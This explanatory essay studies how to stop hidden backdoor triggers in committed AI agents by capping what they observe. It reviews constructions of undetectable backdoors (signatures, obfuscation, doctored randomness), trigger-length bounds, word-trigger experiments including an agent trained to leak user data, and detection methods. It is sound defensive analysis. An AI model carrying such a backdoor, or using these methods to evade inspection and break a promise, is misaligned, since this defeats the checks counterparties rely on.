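# Limiting what an AI agent can observe to block hidden triggers, and what it costs in capability

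## Hidden triggers in an agent that has made a promise

An AI agent is a program, nowadays usually built around a large language model, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it without a person approving each step. Its owner can promise that it will behave in a certain way and then give the other side a copy to check, which no human negotiator can do. A backdoor undermines this check. It is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it receives a particular input or pattern of inputs, called the trigger. Most defences try to find backdoors by examining the model. Another approach leaves the model alone and restricts what the agent can observe, so that the trigger cannot reach it. This usually makes the agent less capable, because it has less information to act on.

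### A promise about water

Two farms draw water from the same reservoir, and an AI agent runs the pump on one of them. The agent observes the water level, a rain forecast, messages from the neighbouring farm, the news and the time. Its owner has promised the neighbour that the agent will stay within a weekly quota. If she believes him, she can plant a crop that will need water in August, but otherwise her best option may be to pump heavily early on, before he does. The owner therefore has good reason to want her to believe him, though in a dry year he may also have good reason to break his promise.

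The owner is the committer, the party that deploys the agent and promises how it will behave. The neighbour is the counterparty, who relies on the promise and wants to be sure of it. To convince her, the owner publishes the agent's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a modern language model) that determine how it responds to any input. She can run the model on her own machine, test it on ten thousand invented droughts and see it keep to the quota in every one. She can also pay an expert to examine the weights. We also assume that the agent at the pump is the one he published, since verifying that is a separate problem.

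She still has to rule out a backdoor that lets the committer's agent break its promise. An odd phrase in a news item might make it run the pump, or a certain sequence of final digits in the water level. Her ten thousand droughts do little to rule this out, because a message of a hundred characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, can take about 10¹⁴³ forms, and the owner needs only one of them to work. He also doesn't need to send it to the agent openly if he can place a news item or slightly alter a sensor reading.

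### A backdoor made from a signature

The worry is more serious because even a thorough inspection can't always find the escape clause. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for some models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm delivers one that does well on the bank's test data, but keeps for itself a way to get any application approved by changing a few of the least significant digits of the amount requested. They define a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains a classifier and returns it with a secret key. The second takes any input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input on which the classifier gives the opposite answer.

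In a crude version of the hidden trigger, the model divides the numbers that make up the input into *n* groups and records whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. This gives a pattern of *n* bits. The model compares it with a stored secret pattern, and if all *n* bits match, it gives whichever answer the input dictates instead of its ordinary one. A random secret pattern matches any given input with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so with *n* in the thousands, no feasible amount of testing will find a match. Yet anyone who knows the pattern can make any input match it by changing at most *n* numbers. Such a pattern is a trigger key, a trigger that works like a password because others cannot feasibly guess it. The weakness of this version is that the model stores the key, so anyone who can read the weights can copy the key and use it.

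A digital signature removes that weakness. The signer holds a private key and gives out a matching verification key. With the private key, the signer can compute a signature, which is a string of bits, for any message. Anyone with the verification key can check that the signature is valid, but cannot feasibly produce a valid one without the private key, even after seeing many valid signatures on other messages.

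The backdoored model reads every input as a message, one bit that encodes a desired output, and a string in the place where a signature would go. Ordinary inputs also have a string there, but the chance that it is a valid signature is negligible. The model checks the string alongside its normal computation. If the signature is valid, the model outputs whatever the bit encodes, and otherwise it outputs exactly what the original model would have.

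In the reservoir example, the message might be the day's readings, and the signature might be hidden in the wording of a news item. On the day the owner wants more water, he signs the readings and gets the item published, and the agent exceeds its quota. The agent never contains his private key. The neighbour, reading every weight, could at most find the part that checks signatures, which wouldn't tell her how to produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even with a complete description of the model, no efficient procedure finds a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Catching the owner once wouldn't help her either, because a recorded trigger gives no way of making a new one for a different message, a property they call non-replicability.

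The theorem concerns a model that maps one input to one output, so it extends from the classifier to the pump only by analogy. But the idea does not depend on what the output means.

### Testing the model and reading the weights

Finding the signature checker would still be very useful to the neighbour. She could not use it to trigger the escape clause, but its presence in a pump controller would be hard to justify, and she could refuse to rely on the promise. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore separate two guarantees, according to what the inspector is allowed to do.

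A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient inspector who can only feed inputs to the model and look at the outputs can tell the backdoored model from a cleanly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if this is also true of inspectors who have the entire model, including every weight and connection. An inspector is efficient if their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter, a number (roughly the *n* above) that the person planting the backdoor can raise at will. An inspector cannot tell the models apart if their chance of raising the alarm is almost the same for both, with a gap that shrinks faster than one over any power of *n*.

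The signature construction works on any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. All digital signatures depend on that assumption. But the backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only under black-box access, where someone can query the model but not inspect it. The construction does not disguise the verification circuit, and the 2022 paper says that someone who has the model may be able to work out that it contains a backdoor. If the owner has published the weights, anyone who downloads them is in that position.

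A different construction achieves white-box undetectability, but for a much narrower class of models. In the method of random Fourier features, the first layer of a network consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, each unit outputs a cosine, and training adjusts only the final layer. The dishonest trainer draws the first layer from a distribution that looks like a bell curve in every direction except a secret one. Adding the secret vector to any input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. To distinguish the doctored numbers from ordinary ones, an inspector would have to solve a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which much of the newer cryptography relies. A second construction does the same for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input.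 It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

This is unsettling for a counterparty because the trainer has to tamper only with his random number generator. He can use the agreed training data and follow the agreed algorithm exactly. A proof that he trained the model as specified would not help her unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

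The white-box construction has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. The trigger is the same secret vector every time, so an observer who sees one altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also report that an outsider without the key can efficiently fool the same model better than the key-holder can. However, the backdoor is easy to plant. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with two standard Python libraries for numerical work, which shows that the owner needs no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests on the weights and outputs found no detectable difference between backdoored and clean models. A few such tests are weak evidence that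 every efficient test must fail, so that claim has to rest on the 2022 proof.

### How far the guarantee now reaches

Networks with one random layer are very different from a language model that reads the news. Three later results come closer to that case, each in a different way.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) builds on the signature idea and hides the check that activates the backdoor. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two equally long programs with the same behaviour. An honest trainer trains a network, converts it to a logical circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back to a network. A dishonest trainer does the same but inserts a backdoor before obfuscating. The two resulting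 networks are white-box indistinguishable, whatever the training method. The result extends to language models if there is a reliable way to hide a secret string in ordinary-looking text. One of the paper's examples is a code in which a correct spelling stands for 0 and a common typo for 1.

This is the only one of the three results that covers language models, and it covers only obfuscated ones, so even the honest model has to be obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that firms have legitimate reasons to obfuscate a model, such as protecting trade secrets and training data. But a counterparty can just as reasonably refuse to rely on a promise from a model that nobody can read. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the method is also far from practical at present because obfuscation this strong takes so much computation.

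*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on already trained image classifiers of the kinds people use, including convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The attack makes small, sparse changes in the last layers of the network and adds random noise to hide them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label 99.5% of the time for a simple convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for the transformer. Three published detectors, run across nine combinations of network and dataset, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is always being right, which means they were right about 56% of the time.

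The proof behind these figures shows that telling the backdoored model from a clean reference model is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The reference is the original network with noise added to its weights, which under a mild condition gives the same answer as the original on every input. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a sound detector would have to accept the noisy version as clean. That is reasonable for an inspector who sees only the delivered model, but a neighbour who had the original weights from elsewhere could compare the two files and see that someone had altered the last layers, though not why. The backdoor also lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The theorem describes the limit of ever wider layers, and at real sizes a loss near the top of that range could be a clue to someone who knows how well the clean model performed.

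Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks with any number of layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range. Theirs is the strongest of the three guarantees. The backdoored model is statistically close to an honest one, so even an inspector with unlimited computing time learns almost nothing from the weights about whether there is a backdoor. The more the first layer compresses the input, the less the inspector learns. This is because honest models of this kind already contain the weak spots that the backdoor exploits, though no efficient search can find them. The dishonest trainer differs from an honest one almost entirely in having arranged to know where one of them is.

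The secret lets the owner change an input substantially while barely changing the output, so he could make an altered reading pass for the original. However, he could not use it to escape the promise, because breaking a quota requires choosing what the agent does.

None of this work proves white-box undetectability for a language-model agent with ordinary trained weights, partly because such a proof must specify the distribution of clean weights. Random features follow a normal distribution by definition, but nobody can write down the distribution of weights after months of training. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which extends the approach to modern image networks, names this as the open problem that must be solved for a full proof. Agents are also difficult because they reason over many steps and call tools. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), a scheme for marking agents with a secret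 key, therefore borrows the idea of key-driven behaviour from the 2022 paper but cannot reuse its constructions directly.

The gap should give the neighbour little comfort, because the lack of a proof that backdoors can hide does not give her a way to find them. The most encouraging result for her side comes from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), which concerns backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a procedure can teach a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, an inspector with full access and as many examples as the attacker used can rerun it and recover the rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret-key triggers of the same mathematical form. The attacker's and the inspector's success rose together when the key was easy to learn, and both stayed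 at chance when it was hard to learn.

But this assumes that the attacker is an outsider who slips bad data into somebody else's training run, and that the inspector already has inputs known to set off the trigger. The reservoir's owner trains his own agent, so he can choose the random numbers or write to the weights directly, and Kaneko's theorem rules out neither. The neighbour has no inputs known to set off the trigger.

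### Counting what gets in

If inspection cannot show whether an agent has a backdoor, one can try to make any backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues both recommend work in that direction, and the 2022 paper analyses one such method, which blurs the input with random noise. A more drastic method is to limit how much the agent can observe, where an observation is anything that reaches it from outside, such as text, images, numbers, tool results or the time. Describing how strict such a limit is requires a unit for measuring observations.

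A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. It takes *k* bits to single out one of 2ᵏ possibilities, so N possibilities correspond to log₂ N bits. Suppose that, over the long run, the rain forecast is dry half the time, light rain a quarter of the time, heavy rain an eighth and storm an eighth. These four values correspond to log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Entropy accounts for how often each value occurs. You learn −log₂ p bits from seeing a value of probability p, so you learn more from rarer values. Entropy is the average of this over all values, weighted by their probabilities. For the forecast it is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, slightly under 2 because the forecast is somewhat predictable.

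Min-entropy is minus the base-2 logarithm of the most likely value's probability. "Dry" has probability ½, so the min-entropy is 1 bit. This is the right measure for secrets because someone guessing starts with the most likely value. A password that is "reservoir" half the time has a min-entropy of 1 bit, whatever the alternatives are.

For a channel into the agent, the number of possible values matters most. Storms occur one day in eight, but an owner who can doctor the forecast can send any of its four values whenever he likes, so he has the full 2 bits to signal with. A bit cap, a hard limit on what an agent observes, therefore limits the number of different observations possible and is expressed as the base-2 logarithm of that number.

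The 2022 construction works only if the input is longer than the signature by more than one bit, and Goldwasser and colleagues note more generally that the input must have more bits than the security parameter. Images and documents easily meet this requirement, but the neighbour could block the trigger by limiting what the agent observes. Suppose the agent saw only the four-valued forecast and the water level rounded to one of 32 steps, and kept no memory between decisions. There would be 4 × 32 = 128 possible observations, or 7 bits. A secure signature does not fit in 7 bits, and a shorter trigger could not stay secret, because the neighbour could run the published model on all 128 observations and check its behaviour.

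That agent would also be unable to read a message from her offering to swap part of next week's quota, or a news report that the dam has cracked. How much this loss matters depends on the task, and no published experiment seems to measure exactly this trade-off between observation and assurance. The nearest evidence comes from work on backdoors and on prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in an agent's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The neighbour may be able to block a trigger that she could never find, if the task needs fewer bits of input than the trigger does.

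## How long a trigger must be to stay secret

The owner wants a short trigger because it has to fit through whatever channel the neighbour leaves open. But the neighbour has a copy of the agent and can try inputs on it for as long as she likes, so she will find a trigger that is too short. A restriction on the agent's observations therefore has to block any trigger with enough bits to make her search hopeless.

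### Guessing a random key

Suppose the owner draws a key of *k* bits at random, with all 2ᵏ values equally likely. The neighbour feeds the agent one value at a time and checks whether the agent exceeds the quota. Each try hits the key with probability 1/2ᵏ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so *Q* tries succeed with probability at most Q/2ᵏ.

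A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, so a trillion different guesses would find it with probability 0.91. With a 128-bit key, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the same number of guesses would succeed with probability 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Someone making a trillion different guesses every second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the 128-bit key by now.

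If the owner picked the key by hand, it is weaker than its length suggests, so *k* should be its min-entropy instead. If the agent accepts *M* different values, the bound rises to MQ/2ᵏ, as if the key were log₂ M bits shorter. The bound also assumes that she learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong. That holds for a program that compares two strings exactly, but often not for a neural network that has learned to recognise a phrase.

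### Testing every input

The neighbour could test all 128 observations of the 7-bit agent, and she can do the same for any agent that observes 40 bits or fewer. Testing shows her what the agent does in every situation it can meet, so she doesn't need to know what she is looking for, and the owner can't hide a trigger with a signature or obfuscation.

The 40 bits have to include anything the agent remembers, since the owner could otherwise deliver a key in pieces. They may also have to include random numbers. Kaneko points out that a model which answers partly at random gets its random numbers either from a seed the inspector can see or from the machine it runs on. The inspector controls that machine during a test, but the owner controls it at the reservoir, so random numbers he supplies there are an input like any other.

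The number of bits she can cover depends on the agent's speed. A small controller that answers a million inputs a second can answer all 2⁴⁰ in 13 days on a single machine. A language model that takes one second per answer would need 35,000 years. At 30 bits it would need 34 years, or 12 days on a thousand machines, so 30 bits is a more realistic threshold for a language model. She also needs an automatic way to recognise a breach. With a quota, she only has to compare two numbers, but if the owner had promised to negotiate in good faith, something would have to judge each of a trillion answers.

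A 20-bit trigger can still reach an agent whose observations are capped at 40 bits. The cap helps only because the defender can find a trigger that short by testing the agent beforehand, so she gains very little from the cap if she never runs the tests.

### Passwords and signatures

A 128-bit key is out of reach of any search, and it isn't long. In lower-case letters and spaces it takes 27 random characters.

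The crude trigger described earlier exposed its key to anyone who read the weights, but the owner can fix this without a signature. Kalavasis and colleagues use a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. The model stores only the stretched version of the key. It stretches each incoming string in the same way and compares the result with the stored value. Someone who reads the weights can see the stored value but cannot feasibly work backwards to the key.

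Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature only to stop anyone who has seen the key from reusing it, and the signature makes the trigger longer. *BLS Signatures*, a draft specification by Boneh, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes an unusually compact scheme with 48-byte signatures and about 126 bits of security, or 96-byte signatures in a variant with smaller public keys. It lists 64 bytes for ECDSA, an older and very common scheme, and signatures in the widely used Ed25519 are the same length. NIST, the US standards agency, defines ML-DSA in its *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* and expects the scheme to resist quantum computers. Open Quantum Safe's *ML-DSA* page lists signatures of 2,420, 3,309 and 4,627 bytes for its three versions.

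| Content of the trigger | Bits | Random lower-case characters |
|---|---|---|
| Password-like key | 128 | 27 |
| BLS signature, short variant | 384 | 81 |
| ECDSA or Ed25519 signature | 512 | 108 |
| BLS signature, long variant | 768 | 162 |
| ML-DSA signature, smallest version | 19,360 | 4,072 |

The owner doesn't need a signature for an escape clause that he uses only once, so the neighbour can't assume that it's safe to let through 300 bits. After the breach she may well find the key in a log of what the agent observed. But by then the water is gone and she no longer relies on the promise, so she has no use for a key that makes his pump exceed its quota again. Reuse matters much more to someone like the dishonest firm with the loan classifier, which wants to sell approvals one at a time and would lose its business if a customer passed the key on.

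Even an owner who expects to cheat repeatedly could store a thousand keys and use each once. By the bound with M = 1,000, this reduces his security by 10 bits, which he can restore by using 138-bit keys. So the designer of a restriction has to plan for a trigger of about 128 bits and can't rely on the larger size of signatures for extra margin.

### Between 40 and 128 bits

In this range the neighbour cannot try every possible trigger on the agent at its normal speed, but she may be able to search faster than the agent runs. With a thousand machines and a year, she can make about 2³⁵ tries if each takes a second, 2⁵⁵ if each takes a microsecond and 2⁶⁵ if each takes a nanosecond. If she makes each try a thousand times faster, or uses a thousand times as many machines, she can search for triggers about 10 bits longer.

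She gains the most by finding the check in the weights. A language model does billions of operations to produce an answer, whereas comparing a stretched string with a stored value takes very few. If she can separate the check from the rest of the model, she can run it alone on fast hardware and find a 60-bit key that looked safe. The owner can deliberately slow the check, as well-designed password storage systems do, and making it a thousand times slower makes up for about 10 bits. But the agent has to run the check on every observation, so a very slow one would show up as unexplained computing time. He would do better with the kind of obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues assume, which prevents her from separating the check at all.

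Whether an inspector can recover an unobfuscated check depends on how it got into the model. Kaneko's theorem covers only rules learned from labelled examples, so it does not apply to an earlier construction by Draguns and colleagues. That construction compiles cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Kaneko notes that an inspector can see every weight in such a model and still have no efficient way to recover the rule.

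The neighbour therefore can't know in advance how large a key she could find. Unless she knows how the owner produced the weights, she should assume that an escape clause might fit in an observation of 60 or 80 bits.

### Triggers made of ordinary words

Most of the backdoors that researchers have built into language models respond to ordinary words, which the model learned to recognise from examples. Two words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry 2 × log₂ 50,000, or about 31 bits, and three carry 47. If word order doesn't matter, the figures are 30 and 44. A three-word trigger therefore has too many possibilities to test exhaustively in theory, but in practice it is much easier to find than a random key with the same number of bits.

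Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters to send a user's stored details to an attacker whenever a query contained certain words. They tested each trigger on 1,000 queries that contained the words and each model on 5,000 general-purpose queries. The last column below converts the rate of accidental firing into bits by taking minus its base-2 logarithm. The result is the length of a random key that would fire equally often by chance.

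| Words in trigger | Bits on paper | Fired when triggered | Fired by accident | Bits implied by accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% | 6–7 |
| 2 | 31 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% | 8–9 |
| 3 | 47 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% | 9–10 |
| 5 | 78 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% | about 10 |

A random 31-bit key would fire by accident about once in two billion inputs, but these two-word triggers fired once in every 300 to 500. At a rate of 0.2%, a tester who ran a thousand ordinary queries would have an 86% chance of seeing the agent misbehave at least once. Going from three words to five adds 31 bits in theory, but the reported rate of accidental firing hardly fell. Zhang and Pei give the rates to only one decimal place, so rounding may hide some improvement.

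Part of the gap arises because Zhang and Pei chose terms that users in a particular field naturally type together, rather than random words. They wanted victims to set off the backdoor without help. If the terms came from a list of 500 that a tester could guess, a pair would carry only 17 bits. The owner of the pump, by contrast, wants to choose the day of the breach. A trigger that fires by accident in an ordinary week would expose him, so he has good reason to prefer a rarer one.

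Inexact versions of a learned trigger can also work. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or corrupted versions often do, and that in some models a single token (a word or a piece of one) is enough. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), substitute words that were not in the original trigger also produced the harmful replies. An older experiment, in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), found less tolerance: on a film-review task, a three-word phrase worked 99.23% of the time, while one of its words alone worked 20.94% of the time.

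Even at that lower rate, the phrase would not stay secret. The neighbour could try each of 50,000 words ten times in half a million runs, whereas trying every three-word phrase once would take about 10¹⁴. If one word of the trigger works on its own a fifth of the time, she has about a 90% chance of seeing it work at least once in ten tries. She would have to separate these hits from the model's ordinary mistakes, which probably account for part of the 20.94%, but she could do that by retesting the few words that stood out.

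One of Kaneko's experiments tried to recover trigger rules without the known triggers that the theorem requires, starting with only the backdoored model and the reply that the attacker wanted. An existing search method, PICCOLO, proposed inputs likely to set off the backdoor, and the inspector labelled each by whether the model gave that reply. This recovered rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, usually with about three times as many examples as an inspector with perfect labels needed, but it mostly failed at ten strings. Eight random words nominally carry 125 bits, so the length of a learned trigger gives the owner little assurance that nobody can find it.

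An owner who relies on ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new examples) therefore has a weaker escape clause than the number of words suggests. But none of this protects the neighbour from an owner who plants an exact check for a random key.

### Finding the words in the weights

Training can also leave traces of the trigger inside the model. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, and that prompting them with special formatting tokens can make them output fragments of those examples, including the trigger. Its scanner searches these fragments for strings that have an unusual effect on the model. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same fixed output, so it is poorly suited to an agent that decides how much water to pump.

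Models do not reliably leak their triggers, either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to recover triggers without running the suspect model. The inspector subtracts a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's to find what fine-tuning changed, then scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly that change acts on it in the early layers. The raw scores are almost useless because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever its purpose. Scores from two unrelated clean models, for example, had a correlation of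 0.78. The inspector therefore compares each token's score with its usual range across a few clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most.

The chosen token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. Khilar finalized the procedure before running these tests. For a two-word trigger, knowing one word leaves about 16 bits unknown, which the neighbour can search in 50,000 tries.

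But Khilar tested the method against attackers who knew about it. When the attacker added the inspector's score to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed on both triggers tested. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model's ordinary accuracy did not change. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms a longer list would cause.

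The method also needs the base model and some clean fine-tuned versions of it, which the neighbour wouldn't have if the owner had trained his agent from scratch. It may also work less well on larger models. Khilar's largest had half a billion parameters, and the paper cites another weights-only detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The test is still worth running because it might catch a careless owner, but one who has prepared an escape clause has probably read the same papers and may know how to avoid detection.

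### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA.

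The guessing bound does not depend on any of this, because it comes from counting possible keys, but signature triggers might be affected. If BLS or Ed25519 turned out to be one of the weak schemes, someone who knew the method could forge a signature, feed it to the agent and show that the escape clause exists, which would help the neighbour. The owner could avoid this by switching to ML-DSA, but his trigger would then be fifty times as long as a BLS signature and much easier to keep out.

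The attacker could also drop the signature and use a 128-bit key, which is enough for a single breach. The model would still need a one-way function to hide that key, but nothing in the statement suggests he would lack one, since ML-DSA itself relies on a one-way hash function.

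## How many bits a task needs

If the agent observes at most 40 bits (30 is more realistic for a language model), the neighbour can test everything it might see, but 128 bits leave room for a key that she will never find. She can insist on the tighter limit only if the agent can do its job with that little information. Researchers in gambling theory, control, scheduling and economics have calculated the minimum for their own problems, and many of their figures are a few bits per decision. These figures assume that something competent has already picked out the relevant bits from the raw data, so a real agent will usually need more.

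### Coarser information never helps a lone decision-maker

The neighbour could cut the 7-bit pump agent down to 6 bits by rounding the water level to 16 steps instead of 32. This cannot improve the agent's decisions, and Blackwell (1951) proved the general result in *Comparison of Experiments*. He treats a source of information as an experiment, which assigns a probability to each possible observation in each possible state of the world. One experiment is a garbling of another if you can produce its results from the other's by merging values or adding randomness, without looking at the world again. A decision-maker can achieve any expected losses with the original that he can achieve with the garbled version, because he could garble the original himself and then act as before.

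Conversely, if one experiment is at least as good as another in every decision problem, the second is a garbling of the first. In 1951 Blackwell proved this only for two possible states, but QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the general version. The theorem applies to any Bayesian decision-maker, meaning one who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and maximises expected utility. It does not cover games, where other players react to what the agent knows and knowing less can be an advantage.

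Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way. The neighbour could also reach 6 bits by keeping all 32 water levels and reducing the forecast to "dry" or "not dry". Both versions allow 64 possible observations, but neither is a garbling of the other, so the better choice depends on the task. An agent that mainly has to prevent overflow needs the exact level, whereas one that plans a week's irrigation may benefit more from a detailed forecast.

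The theorem also does not give the size of the loss, which can be zero. If the pump can only be on or off, and the best rule is to switch it at 3 metres, "above" or "below" is as useful as a reading to the millimetre. In general, an agent with eight possible actions never needs more than 3 bits per decision, because a sender who knows the best action could transmit its number.

The sender then does most of the thinking, and it might be dishonest. But if the neighbour has tested all eight messages and the agent keeps to its quota after each, no sender can make it break the quota. A bad sender can only make the agent pump at the wrong times, which is the owner's problem. The neighbour would have to trust the sender if the promise depended on facts the sender reports, such as a promise to stop pumping whenever the water level falls below 2 metres.

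### What a bit is worth to a gambler

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) links bits to money through the example of a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games before betting closes. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire makes no errors, he can bet everything each time and double his money with every game.

Now suppose the wire is right with probability *q* and wrong with probability *p*. Staking everything still gives the highest expected wealth, but it eventually ruins him. With *q* = 0.9, he has only a 12% chance of surviving 20 games. Kelly therefore maximises the long-run growth rate, G = lim (1/N) log₂(V_N/V₀), where V₀ is the starting capital and V_N the capital after *N* bets. The best policy is to stake a fraction q − p each time, which gives

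G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q.

With *q* = 0.9 the gambler stakes 80% of his money and G is 0.531, so in the long run his capital grows by about 44% per game.

The figure of 0.531 is also the mutual information between the wire and the results, which is the average amount by which seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of the result and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains after the message arrives. Kelly shows that side information raises the growth rate by exactly its mutual information for any number of outcomes and any odds, provided the track takes no cut.

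A message with 2ᵏ possible values carries at most *k* bits of mutual information, so a cap of *k* bits also limits what the gambler can gain from it. But he may not need more. In a race between eight equally likely horses, a perfect tip carries 3 bits. A live video of the stables contains millions of bits, but it would not increase his winnings once he has the tip.

The result depends on the gambler being able to reinvest his winnings and divide his stake freely. Kelly contrasts him with a man whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. At even money, this man gains an average of 2q − 1 dollars a week, which is 20 cents with a wire that is right 60% of the time and 80 cents with one that is right 90% of the time. For the gambler who reinvests, the growth rates are 0.029 and 0.531. The better wire is worth 4 times as much as the worse one to the man with the fixed bet and 18 times as much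 to the gambler. A designer therefore can't tell how much a restriction will reduce an agent's payoff directly from the number of bits it removes, unless that payoff compounds as the gambler's does.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Kelly considered assigning a cost to each combination of message sent and message received, but thought this too general to be illuminating. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, does something close to it. Applied to decisions, it starts with a loss d(x, a) for taking action *a* when the state of the world is *x*, and a limit *D* on the average loss that the owner will accept. The number of bits needed per decision is then

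R(D) = min I(X; A), subject to an average loss of at most D.

Here I(X; A) is the mutual information between state and action, and the minimum is over all possible rules for choosing actions. Discarding information that does not change the action does not reduce capability.

Suppose the agent has to call each day wet or dry, wet and dry days are equally likely, and the loss is the share of wrong calls. The formula becomes R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). An agent that may be wrong 10% of the time needs 0.531 bits a day, the same figure as for the gambler, and one that must always be right needs 1 bit.

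If a quantity follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the loss is the squared error, the formula is R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D). Each extra bit halves the typical error. If the water level has a standard deviation of 1 metre, a typical error of 1 centimetre takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and a typical error of 1 millimetre takes about 10 bits.

Reaching these rates requires encoding many decisions together. A gauge that reports each reading separately in a fixed-length message would need about 8 bits per reading to get within a centimetre. That is still far below 40 bits, so when a task depends on a few measured quantities, the neighbour can demand a strict cap with very little loss to the owner.

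### Keeping an unstable reservoir in check

A pump agent's decisions are not independent, since any error it makes this week affects the level next week. Control theorists write this as

x(t+1) = λ x(t) + u(t) + v(t),

where *x* is the deviation from the target level, *u* the controller's correction and *v* a random disturbance such as rain. If λ is below 1, deviations shrink without help. Suppose instead that λ is 1.5 per week, perhaps because every farm on the reservoir pumps harder when it sees the level falling. A 10-centimetre shortfall would become 15 centimetres after a week and 5.8 metres after ten.

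The data-rate theorem gives the least information that can prevent this. A system may have several modes, or independent patterns of movement, each with its own growth factor λᵢ. A controller can keep it bounded only if it receives more than

R = Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step,

where the sum covers the unstable modes, those with |λᵢ| of at least 1. At each step the range of possible levels stretches by a factor of λ, while a message of R bits divides that range into 2ᴿ parts, so the controller falls behind unless 2ᴿ is greater than λ. Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control. Part I*, trace the theorem from systems with bounded disturbances to ones with random, unbounded disturbances. For the reservoir it requires more than log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits a week. A second mode with a growth factor of 1.2 would raise this to 0.85, and a mode that dies out by itself would add nothing.

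A message of fixed length can't contain 0.585 bits. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the controller needs exactly ⌊λ⌋ + 1 different messages, where ⌊λ⌋ is λ rounded down. For λ = 1.5, that is two messages, or one bit.

One bit can be enough. Suppose the agent knows that the level is within 20 centimetres of the target, and that the weather moves it by at most 1 centimetre a week. From the bit, the agent learns whether the level is too high or too low. If it is too high, the deviation is between 0 and 20 centimetres and would grow to between 0 and 30 in a week. The agent pumps out 15 centimetres' worth, so the deviation is at most 15 in either direction, or 16 with the weather. After another week the limit falls to 13, and it eventually settles at 4. Without the bit, a 20-centimetre deviation would pass 1 metre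 in four weeks.

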